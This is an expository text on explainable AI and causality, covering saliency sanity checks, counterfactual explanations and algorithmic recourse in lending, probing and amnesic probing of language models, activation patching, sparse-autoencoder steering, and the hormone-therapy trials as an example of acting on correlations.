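Different methods also score the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that researchers complete a ten-item checklist, stating among other things how they treated absent inputs and what baseline they used. This would not make the scores agree, but readers could at least see which question each one answers.

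### Saliency maps

For images, the inputs are pixels, and a saliency map shows their scores as bright and dark areas. Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps often outline the object a person would point to, which makes them convincing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the maps depend on the network at all. In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it must change when the weights do. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two modified gradient methods, guided backpropagation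 and guided Grad-CAM, among those whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't explain what the network has learned, and may do little more than trace edges in the picture.

Later work has both used and criticised the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that one popular method's maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and that a modified version of the method removed most of the outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted that object and passed. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method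 than it first seemed.

Researchers still routinely run the test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the network's output depends on the highlighted pixels. One can check the latter by changing those pixels and running the network again.

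## Counterfactual explanations of decisions and advice on what to change

A bank can tell a rejected applicant which change would have led to approval, instead of scoring the inputs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) call such statements counterfactual explanations and give the example of someone who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. They hope people can use these explanations to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The last use is the hardest, because a statement about what the program would have done with other inputs is not yet advice about what to do.

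### The smallest change that flips a decision

Let x be the applicant's inputs, f the trained function and y′ the output that the applicant wanted. The method searches for new inputs x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the output for x′ is far from the desired output y′. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the new inputs and the real ones. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

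Pounds, years and test scores have no common unit, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is how far a typical person lies from the median. Suppose an applicant could get a loan with 25,000 more in income or 5,000 more in savings. If the MAD is 20,000 for income and 10,000 for savings, the distances are 1.25 and 0.5, and the explanation will mention savings. If the MAD for savings is only 2,000, the second distance is 2.5 and the explanation will mention income, even though the lending model is the same.

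A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They then asked what changes to these inputs would give each of five students an average prediction. With squared distances and no adjustment for scale, the answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although the students' real averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7. With the formula above, the answers left the students' real grade averages unchanged and were easier to understand. For example, one black student would have received an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test.

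That answer is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

Pearl starts from a given change and works out the outcome, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from a desired outcome and look for a change that would produce it. Pearl infers the background factors of the case and holds them fixed, but lets everything downstream of the change adjust. Wachter and colleagues keep every other input at its recorded value, and they state that they use no causal model of the world.

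The second difference disappears for a question about the program alone, because a clerk who edits one field leaves the others as they were. It also disappears when the file contains a mistake. If the bank recorded an income of 75,000 for someone who earned 100,000, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues treat the inputs as independent partly because people can use the explanations to check their data for errors. This is a good reason, but it does not cover an applicant whose file is correct and who wants to change the facts.

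### Typing 85 and earning 85

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the problem with a simple loan rule. Recourse is their subject: the actions by which a person can reverse an unfavourable decision. With all amounts in thousands of dollars, the bank approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225.

The applicant has an income of 75 and savings of 25, for a total of 200. The total would reach 225 if income rose to 100 or savings rose to 30, with the other field unchanged.

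But people save part of what they earn. Suppose savings = 0.3 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects this applicant's savings. Pearl's three steps then give a different answer. From the applicant's record, we get u = 25 − 22.5 = 2.5. If income is 85, savings become 25.5 + 2.5 = 28 and the total is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225, so a raise of 10 is enough.

| Change | Income | Savings | Total | Question it answers |
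|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk types 100 as income | 100 | 25 | 225 | What would the program return for other entries? |
| Clerk types 30 as savings | 75 | 30 | 225 | The same |
| Clerk types 85 as income | 85 | 25 | 210 | The same |
| Applicant earns 85 | 85 | 28 | 225 | What would the program return if the applicant's life were different? |
| Applicant earns 100 | 100 | 32.5 | 262.5 | The same |

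The program rejects the applicant if a clerk types in an income of 85 but accepts them if they earn that much, because earning it also changes their savings. All the figures are correct, but an applicant who took the first row as advice would look for a raise of 25 when 10 would be enough.

Ignoring such effects can also make advice fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team asks how to increase the yield of its rice paddy. With the other inputs held fixed, the smallest change that raises the predicted yield is a higher location. But every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may be no better after the move. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs named in an explanation generally produces the input values given there only if those inputs affect none of the others. They therefore suggest calling explanations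 of the older kind "contrastive" rather than counterfactual.

An alternative method searches over actions instead of inputs. It looks for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and would result in inputs for which the program returns the desired output. This set never takes more effort than a feasible action taken from a nearest-change explanation, because the search includes that action among its candidates.

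The method also distinguishes features that can change from those a person can change directly. Race cannot change, and a credit score can change only through something else, such as paying off a debt. A person can change a bank balance directly, but the kind of action matters. If someone borrows from relatives and goes on saving, the usual causes of the balance still affect it, so Karimi and colleagues add the borrowed amount to the savings equation instead of replacing the equation.

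One test of the method used German credit records. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. The nearest change that would reverse the decision was being 38. The causal method instead advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the study's measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. For 50 rejected applicants, the nearest-change advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

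These gains depend on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the records by linear regression, after assuming the direction of each arrow. No applicant followed the advice, so the comparison shows only how much one can gain if the equations are right. In the loan example, a modest error in the equations makes the advice fail. If the applicant's rent goes up and only a tenth of the raise reaches the savings account, an income of 85 gives savings of 26 and a total of 215, and the bank refuses the loan again. The applicant would have needed an income of about 92.

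Karimi and colleagues admit that people rarely know the true causal model. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one may learn the model from data by assuming no hidden confounding, which can be unrealistic. But a bank that offers the nearest change as advice also makes causal assumptions. It assumes either that the inputs do not affect each other or that the applicant can hold the rest fixed without effort, and both are usually false.

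### Causes that the nearest change leaves out

The applicant may not want advice, only to know what caused the program to reject the application. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) asks whether nearest-change explanations identify that cause. He applies Woodward's test, intervening on one input while holding the others fixed.

By this test, whatever the method finds is a cause or part of one. If raising savings to 30 flips the decision, savings are a cause. If the decision flips only when income and marital status change together, the two form a cause jointly. The method may miss other causes, because it looks for the smallest change, and an input that flips the decision only at a more distant value is also a cause. The applicant with an income of 75 and savings of 25 may hear only about savings, although an income of 100 would also have been enough.

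The omission matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank's model used his race. A dishonest bank could define distance so that changing race always counts as a bigger change than changing income or debt. Its explanations would then all be true, but none would mention race. An honest bank may also leave out race if it restricts explanations to things that applicants can change.

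Baron proposes giving people one list of every input, and every group of inputs, that could have changed the output, and a second list of practical suggestions. Separating the two is sensible, because age may be grounds for a complaint even though nobody can become six years younger to get a loan. However, a complete list for 20 inputs would require testing more than a million groups, each at many values, and Baron leaves open whether that is feasible.

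His definition also counts irrelevant inputs as parts of a cause. Suppose the loan rule does not use an applicant's phone number. Changing savings and phone number together still flips the decision, so the phone number counts as part of a cause. Requiring that each change in the group be necessary for the flip would fix this. The nearest-change method already meets that requirement, because dropping an unnecessary change always brings the new inputs closer to the real ones.

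Applicants may learn little even from the repaired list. Under the loan rule, a large enough change in income or savings would reverse any rejection, so every rejected applicant would get the same list of causes. This hardly matters for Alex, who wants to know about one input. Testing race directly, by changing it alone and together with other entries and rerunning the model, would serve him better. Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend statistics on many decisions over explanations of single ones for finding out whether a bank disadvantages a whole group.

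### A better score or a better outcome

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) separates explanations of why a model produced an output from explanations that guide action. The second kind needs a causal model of the target system, because people act by changing their circumstances rather than the model's inputs directly. The paper extends the loan example with a safety deposit box, which customers rent once their savings exceed a million. All customers with a box get loans, so a model trained on the records may learn to predict approval for anyone who has one. Having a box then explains the model's prediction, but advising an applicant to rent one would be absurd, because the loan still depends on income and savings, and renting a box raises neither.

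Suppose, however, that the bank replaces its old rule with the trained model. Renting a box now gets an applicant the loan because it changes the score, but it doesn't make the applicant any more able to repay. Advice can therefore help an applicant get approved but be bad for the bank, and perhaps for the borrower too, who may end up with a debt they can't repay.

The recourse method of Karimi and colleagues does not rule out advice that gets a loan approved without making the applicant more likely to repay it. Its causal equations describe how the inputs affect each other but leave out repayment, and it counts advice as successful if the program's output changes. Advising people on how to become better borrowers would require another equation for how repayment depends on income, savings and whatever else affects it, including things the bank never asks about. Advice on getting approved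 also helps people repay only where the program's inputs are causes of repayment and the advice works through them.

In medicine, usually only the outcome matters. Wachter and colleagues also explained a network that estimates the risk of diabetes, and told one woman that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A lower score alone does not help her. The network's response to a different insulin value does not show whether a treatment that changes her insulin level would protect her from the disease, because that depends on her body.

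Beckers adds that good advice must also cover what to leave alone. Suppose savings equal 0.3 × income plus an initial deposit, and an applicant has an income of 50 and a deposit of 25. Savings are then 40, the total is 250, and the bank would approve. An adviser correctly tells the applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient. The applicant concludes that the savings are not needed and spends 20 of them, so the total falls to 150 and the bank refuses. The adviser should have added that the explanation holds only if nobody interferes with the savings. Savings just above 45, by contrast, are sufficient whatever the income.

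There is evidence that people confuse a change in the score with a change in the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, 93 participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, such as an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse.

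That sentence can be true of a good predictive model, because people with high salaries rent penthouses, but it gives no reason to think that renting one would raise Tom's pay. Yet participants who read such explanations were more likely to treat the factors as real-world causes, as measured by whether they would recommend that Tom act on each one. In the second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. The explanations were invented and all pointed in the same direction, so the size of the effect may differ for real systems. Still, the reminder is easy for a bank to add, and it addresses a mistake that readers can easily make given how the explanation is worded.

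### Whether explanation needs the true causal model

If advice needs a causal model, every explanation may need one too. Karimi argued in 2026 that knowing the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for explaining AI. Karimi considers six questions about data, predictive models and single decisions, and counts an answer as "accurate and complete" only if it matches the true causal model.

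Sufficiency follows directly from the definition. The true model determines the correct answers, so anyone who has the model can find them. The proof goes through the six questions one by one, but the result follows mainly from the definition.

The necessity theorem states that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one of the six questions wrong. Its proof assumes that the questions are "separating", which means that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. Since an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true model's, the theorem just restates this assumption together with the definition of a correct answer.

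The assumption is also not harmless. Suppose that in one model a patient survives if a background factor U is 1, which has probability 0.7. In a second model the patient survives if U is 0, and U is 1 with probability 0.3. The models have different equations and different probabilities for U, yet no observation, intervention or counterfactual about survival distinguishes them. One must either exclude such pairs or say that the second model is wrong about the "underlying factors", even though it only labels them differently.

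Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal. He compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the prediction rule with the lowest achievable error, which researchers can rarely compute but still try to approach. The comparison does not quite work, because Karimi's standard of a good explanation already mentions the true causal model. A classifier's error rate can be defined without mentioning the optimal classifier, so it is informative to learn which rule minimises it. The theorems would have been informative too if they had used an independent standard, such as whether people who read an explanation can predict the effect of a change.

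The necessity claim is also about all six questions together, and hardly anybody asks all six. In the earlier drug example, an analyst used records and a diagram to find the effect of treating everyone, without knowing the equations. The loan applicant needs to know how much of a raise would go into savings, but not how savings arise in the general population. Karimi allows for this in practice, taking a position that is much weaker than the theorem and much easier to accept. He recommends partial and approximate causal models, and he concedes that explanations based on correlations may suffice for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies.

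For a person who wants only the predictive model explained, the relevant causal model is the program's own. Karimi describes its variables as the network's inputs, layers and outputs. The bank already has this model in the code and the trained weights. A nearest-change explanation can be entirely correct for this person without a causal model of the world, as long as it includes no claim about what the applicant should do.

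But a true causal model is not sufficient for an explanation. Publishing the loan rule would nearly explain its decisions, because the rule fits on one line and anyone can work out the effect of a change. The weights of a neural network are just as exact a causal model of the network, but reading billions of them would not help an applicant at all. Karimi acknowledges this too, and calls for methods that group a network's low-level parts into a smaller number of variables that people can understand. But his definition of an accurate and complete answer requires only that the answer be correct, not that it be short enough to follow or relevant to the person who asked.

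## Correlation and intervention inside neural networks

Researchers look for understandable variables inside neural networks, including language models. A language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list layer by layer before predicting a word. Researchers can ask which properties of the word correlate with these numbers, how changing them affects the predictions, and what the model would have predicted for a particular sentence had they been different. They have asked all three questions about part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

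### Reading part of speech

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. To build one for part of speech, researchers run a language model on sentences whose words are already correctly tagged, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the tags. They use its accuracy on new sentences to answer a What-question about the language model, of the form P(tag | activations).

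A probe's high accuracy may come from its own training rather than from what the language model has learned about grammar. Activations usually reveal which word they belong to, so a flexible probe can memorise that "walk" is mostly a verb. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 tags.

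| Probe | Real tags (% correct) | Random tags (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on real tags, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 per cent, but more selective, at 31.4. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from that layer.

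*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language and is best solved by pure memorisation, because each word always has the same random tag. In real language, *love* can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned the random tags with 74 per cent accuracy, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part of speech, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations actually encode the property.

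That goes too far if "encode" implies that the language model uses the property. Suppose two of the activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words, and the later layers use only h₁. A probe that reads h₂ is always right, and it may be highly selective, but changing h₂ would not change any of the model's predictions.

### Removing part of speech

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a four-step procedure to test whether the predictions of BERT, a language model from Google, get worse when the information is removed.

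1. Train a linear probe to predict part of speech from the activations.
2. Erase the directions in the activations that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest tag.
4. Pass the altered activations on to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Ablation means removing a component or a piece of information to see what changes. For the result to count as the effect of part of speech, the procedure must affect the predictions only through part of speech, which is Woodward's second condition on an intervention. Erasing hundreds of directions could easily destroy other information too, so Elazar and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. They also supplied the correct tags again and retrained the final step to see whether accuracy recovered.

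With the word itself visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly 94.12 per cent of the time. Erasing a fine classification into 45 tags reduced accuracy to 12.31 per cent, while erasing random directions reduced it to 56.47 per cent. For a coarse classification into 12 tags, the corresponding figures were 61.92 and 89.65 per cent. Giving the tags back to BERT largely restored its accuracy.

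By contrast, erasing information about where phrases begin did not make BERT's predictions any worse, even though a probe could detect these beginnings with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 for guessing. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six is a small sample, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers than the one tested. But the layers where a property is easiest to read are not necessarily those where it matters. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing the coarse tags did most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

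*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment and compares the original procedure with two that erase fewer directions. Mean projection erases one direction per tag, which runs from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that tag. LEACE erases the same number of directions and provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, which was 94.12 before any erasure.

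| Procedure | Fine tags erased | Random directions erased | Coarse tags erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2020 results | 12.31 | 56.47 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Original, repeated in 2025 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 65.39 | 93.85 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 70.96 | 94.01 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

In the 2025 repeat, the original procedure failed its own control for fine tags, because erasing random directions did even more damage than erasing part of speech. The procedure had applied 765 projections to a list of only 768 numbers, so little information of any kind can have remained. With the gentler procedures, random erasure does almost nothing, so the loss from erasing part of speech is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on it. That loss is 23 to 29 percentage points for fine tags, compared with 82 under the original procedure, and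 4 to 7 for coarse tags, compared with 32. The question "What if the part of speech were missing?" is therefore incomplete without a method of removal.

Researchers can also change a property instead of erasing it. In "The key … on the table", a model normally fills the gap with "is". Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit the activations so that "are" becomes more likely, and check that the intended property has changed and unrelated ones have not. Their method doesn't need a probe. In the last layer, it moves the activations in the direction that raises the score of "are" relative to "is". The resulting change of verb shows that the experimenter can control the output, but not that the model ordinarily chooses its verb by whether the subject is singular.

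### Probe accuracy as a guide to behaviour

More recent studies test whether a good probe score predicts a model's behavior. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes on 32 models to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often each model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. None of the three types of probe significantly predicted the models' overall scores, but two did for one grammatical phenomenon, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. However, a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar closely tracked the scores for irregular word forms. A match between a probe and one phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on the structure the probe finds.

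This comparison between models is itself associational. It shows that probe accuracy is a poor way to find the model with the best grammar, but it can't show that any particular model ignores grammatical structure.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight stages of training, for a total of 48 combinations. Probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage on. Xun then intervened by steering, which means pushing the activations along the direction that the probe read, and compared the effect with pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations there was no detectable difference. Steering made the answers worse in four and improved them in one. Chance alone would produce about two detectable differences among the 48.

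The null results concern a simple push at one layer, and Xun does not conclude that steering is impossible. A variable that a probe can read so early in training may also be obvious from the wording of the prompt, before the model has learned to use it. That would explain why the probe was nearly perfect at first, while the largest model's own answers were close to chance. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports a milder mismatch for part of speech itself. Additional training that covered all parts of speech raised probe accuracy most, by up to 0.45 percentage points, but did not give the best results on later tasks.

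### Running one sentence again

Averages like those for BERT belong on the second rung. Elazar and colleagues also looked at individual predictions in the version where BERT had to guess a hidden word. After they erased part-of-speech information, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" in one case and from "of" to "say" in another. The claim that BERT would have predicted "rotate" if that information had been missing is a counterfactual claim about a single case. It is easy to check because BERT's top prediction involves no chance and one can run the same case again, as with the lending model earlier.

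Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a rerun must use the same random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to do this when nobody saved those numbers. They treat each word in the text as the one for which the model's score plus a random number was highest. Following Pearl's three steps, they infer random numbers that could have produced the observed text, intervene on the model, and rerun it with those numbers. They tested common ways of editing models with this method and found considerable side effects, such as edits concerning gender that altered unrelated text.

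The answer depends on how the program draws its words. Suppose a model gives "walks" a probability of 0.5, "runs" 0.25 and "sleeps" 0.25, and an intervention changes these to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in a list of the words, and outputs the word at which the total first exceeds that number. If the order is walks, runs, sleeps, an observed "runs" means that the number was between 0.5 and 0.75, and after the intervention the same number yields "sleeps". If the order is runs, walks, sleeps, the number was below 0.25, and the word remains "runs". Programs that use these two orders have identical probabilities before and after the intervention but different counterfactuals. The order can be read from the program but not from the model's probabilities alone.

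Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more doubtful about counterfactual claims, which they call "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". One of their examples uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the experimenter replaces its layer 5 activations with those from "The Colosseum is in", the output might change to "Rome". In their view, patching carries out the action step of counterfactual reasoning but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

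This is too strict for a deterministic network, because the code and weights supply the structural model and leave no background factors to infer. If the patched run outputs "Rome", the model would have output "Rome" with those activations in layer 5. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question, but the two do coincide in this case.

Their doubts are much better founded when researchers claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Suppose a model predicts a noun whenever h₁ or h₂ is 1.

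| Activations before the edit | Edit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 | None | Not a noun |
| h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 | Set h₁ to 1 | Noun |
| h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 | Set h₂ to 1 | Noun |
| h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 | Set h₁ to 0 | Noun |
| h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 | Set h₂ to 0 | Noun |
| h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 | Set both to 0 | Not a noun |

A researcher who tests h₁ first finds that setting it to 1 is sufficient for a noun, and might call it "the noun unit". But setting h₂ to 1 has the same effect, so h₁ is not unique. When both are 1, h₁ is also not necessary, because h₂ acts as a backup, like the second assassin. Reruns can reveal this, but only if the researcher also tests h₂ and the combination, and a real network has too many combinations to test them all. Whether a component is necessary can also depend on what replaces its activations, which might be zeros, their average, or values from another sentence.

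Reruns also do not show which variables the edited activations correspond to. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in location, age, material and purpose, and the copied activations may carry all of these differences. The output "Rome" therefore does not establish that layer 5 represents location. Supporting that claim would require varying location separately from the other properties over many prompts, and even then a different division of the activations into variables might fit equally well.

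### Describing features by their inputs or by their outputs

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to divide activations into variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active on a word if the autoencoder uses it there. To find out what a feature means, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common, which answers a What-question. Alternatively, they can look at which words the feature makes more likely.

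*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes war-related words more likely. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Researchers tested descriptions of thousands of features in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature according to its description, and others that should not. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it generated text, and a language model judge had to use the description to pick the resulting texts out of three sets. Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often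 by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined the two usually did best on both tests.

The researchers also compared by hand 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41 per cent of pairs and had no clear relation in 13 per cent. In the rest, the output description was more general or concerned another aspect of the feature. Both descriptions can be correct and still differ, since they answer different questions. Scoring descriptions both ways has become more common, for example in *SAEExplainer* (2026).

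The difference matters to anyone who wants to steer a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features of Google's Gemma 2 models on whether they respond to their associated words and whether amplifying them makes those words more likely. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another, in layer 22, did not respond to the word "hair", yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

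Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two- to threefold if one discards features with little effect on the output, but that figure compares their results with another team's published results. The gain within their own runs was smaller but still useful. The best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the topic in the prompt scored about 1.07.

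*Look Before You Steer* (2026) starts with features that are more active on task prompts than on neutral ones, then drops those with almost no effect on the output. Between 2.7 and 46 per cent of the remaining features, depending on the layer, did not respond as required at any tested strength. Researchers can reasonably use activity on relevant texts to choose candidate features, but they still have to amplify each one to see its effect.

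### How researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues measured how often papers on the inner workings of models claim more than their methods can support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and the wording of each claim on a ladder with three rungs: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Probing counts as associational and patching as interventional, while phrases like "encodes" or "the circuit" count as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims, and two rungs higher in 12.4 per cent. Excluding cases that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowered the first figure to 47.0 per cent. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the overclaiming.

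The range from 47 to 54 per cent makes the result look more precise than it is. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven models then classified the same claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 per cent depending on the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it classified 42 per cent as overstated.

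The paper also ranks "encodes" inconsistently. Its annotation rules put the word on the third rung, but a checklist at the end puts "X encodes Y" on the first. Elsewhere the paper says that an intervention would show whether a model encodes a concept, which suggests the second rung. The second seems best, since whether a model's predictions generally depend on part of speech is an interventional question. With that reading, some of the gaps would shrink by a rung.

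The study measures how papers word their claims, not whether those claims are true. The annotators treated "may encode" like "encodes", and several groups have replicated findings from one of the papers with overstated wording. The study supports the conclusion that a reader often cannot tell from a paper's verbs what kind of experiment its authors did.

### Whether success on tasks is enough

Some researchers think so much attention to causal claims is misplaced. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which Joshi and colleagues discuss. Researchers would choose tasks on which success brings them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Measures such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the activations can't replace these tasks, because a method can score well on such measures and reveal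 little about the model.

This view has considerable merit, because steering a model and checking its behaviour yields interventional (second-rung) evidence, whatever the steered direction is called. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge successes of this kind, including directions that reliably make a model refuse requests, and concepts from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve.

They reply that success on a task justifies a conclusion about other situations only if it rules out explanations that wouldn't hold in those situations. Probes built on autoencoder features have done well in testing and then failed when the data changed. A pragmatist can answer by adding harder and more varied tasks, which is enough for many purposes but doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought to test.

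Joshi and colleagues prefer a proof of identification, which states the conditions under which a method recovers the same variables every time. Those conditions may not hold in practice. For example, one method they describe recovers concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them. But a researcher can check the data for this problem before relying on the result, whereas a good score on a task doesn't show what to check.

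## What is lost, and what is not, when action rests on associations

Outside neural networks too, a formula can predict well and still be a poor guide to action. Doctors, advertisers and hospitals have used associations that were accurate in their own records, but experiments or closer checks later showed that acting on them would have bad results.

### Control: hormones and heart disease

Many women take oestrogen, often combined with the hormone progestin, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s doctors also came to believe that these hormones protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. The belief rested on studies comparing women who took hormones with women who did not. When researchers pooled these studies in 1998, the risk of coronary heart disease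 was 0.70 times that of non-users among women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 times among women taking the combination.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the belief that the combined hormone pill prevents heart disease. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that it randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the combined pill or a dummy pill, and ended this trial early, after 5.6 years, because of a higher risk of breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups, was 1.29 for coronary heart disease, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63, and 1.41 for stroke. Doctors who prescribed the combined pill to prevent heart disease were trying to control an outcome that the pill did not improve.

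It is less certain how much the hormones harm the heart. A second trial within the Initiative gave oestrogen alone to women without a uterus and found no significant increase in coronary disease. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* pooled ten trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events, though oestrogen alone led to more strokes. The clearest loss is therefore the expected cut in risk of about a third, which the trials did not confirm.

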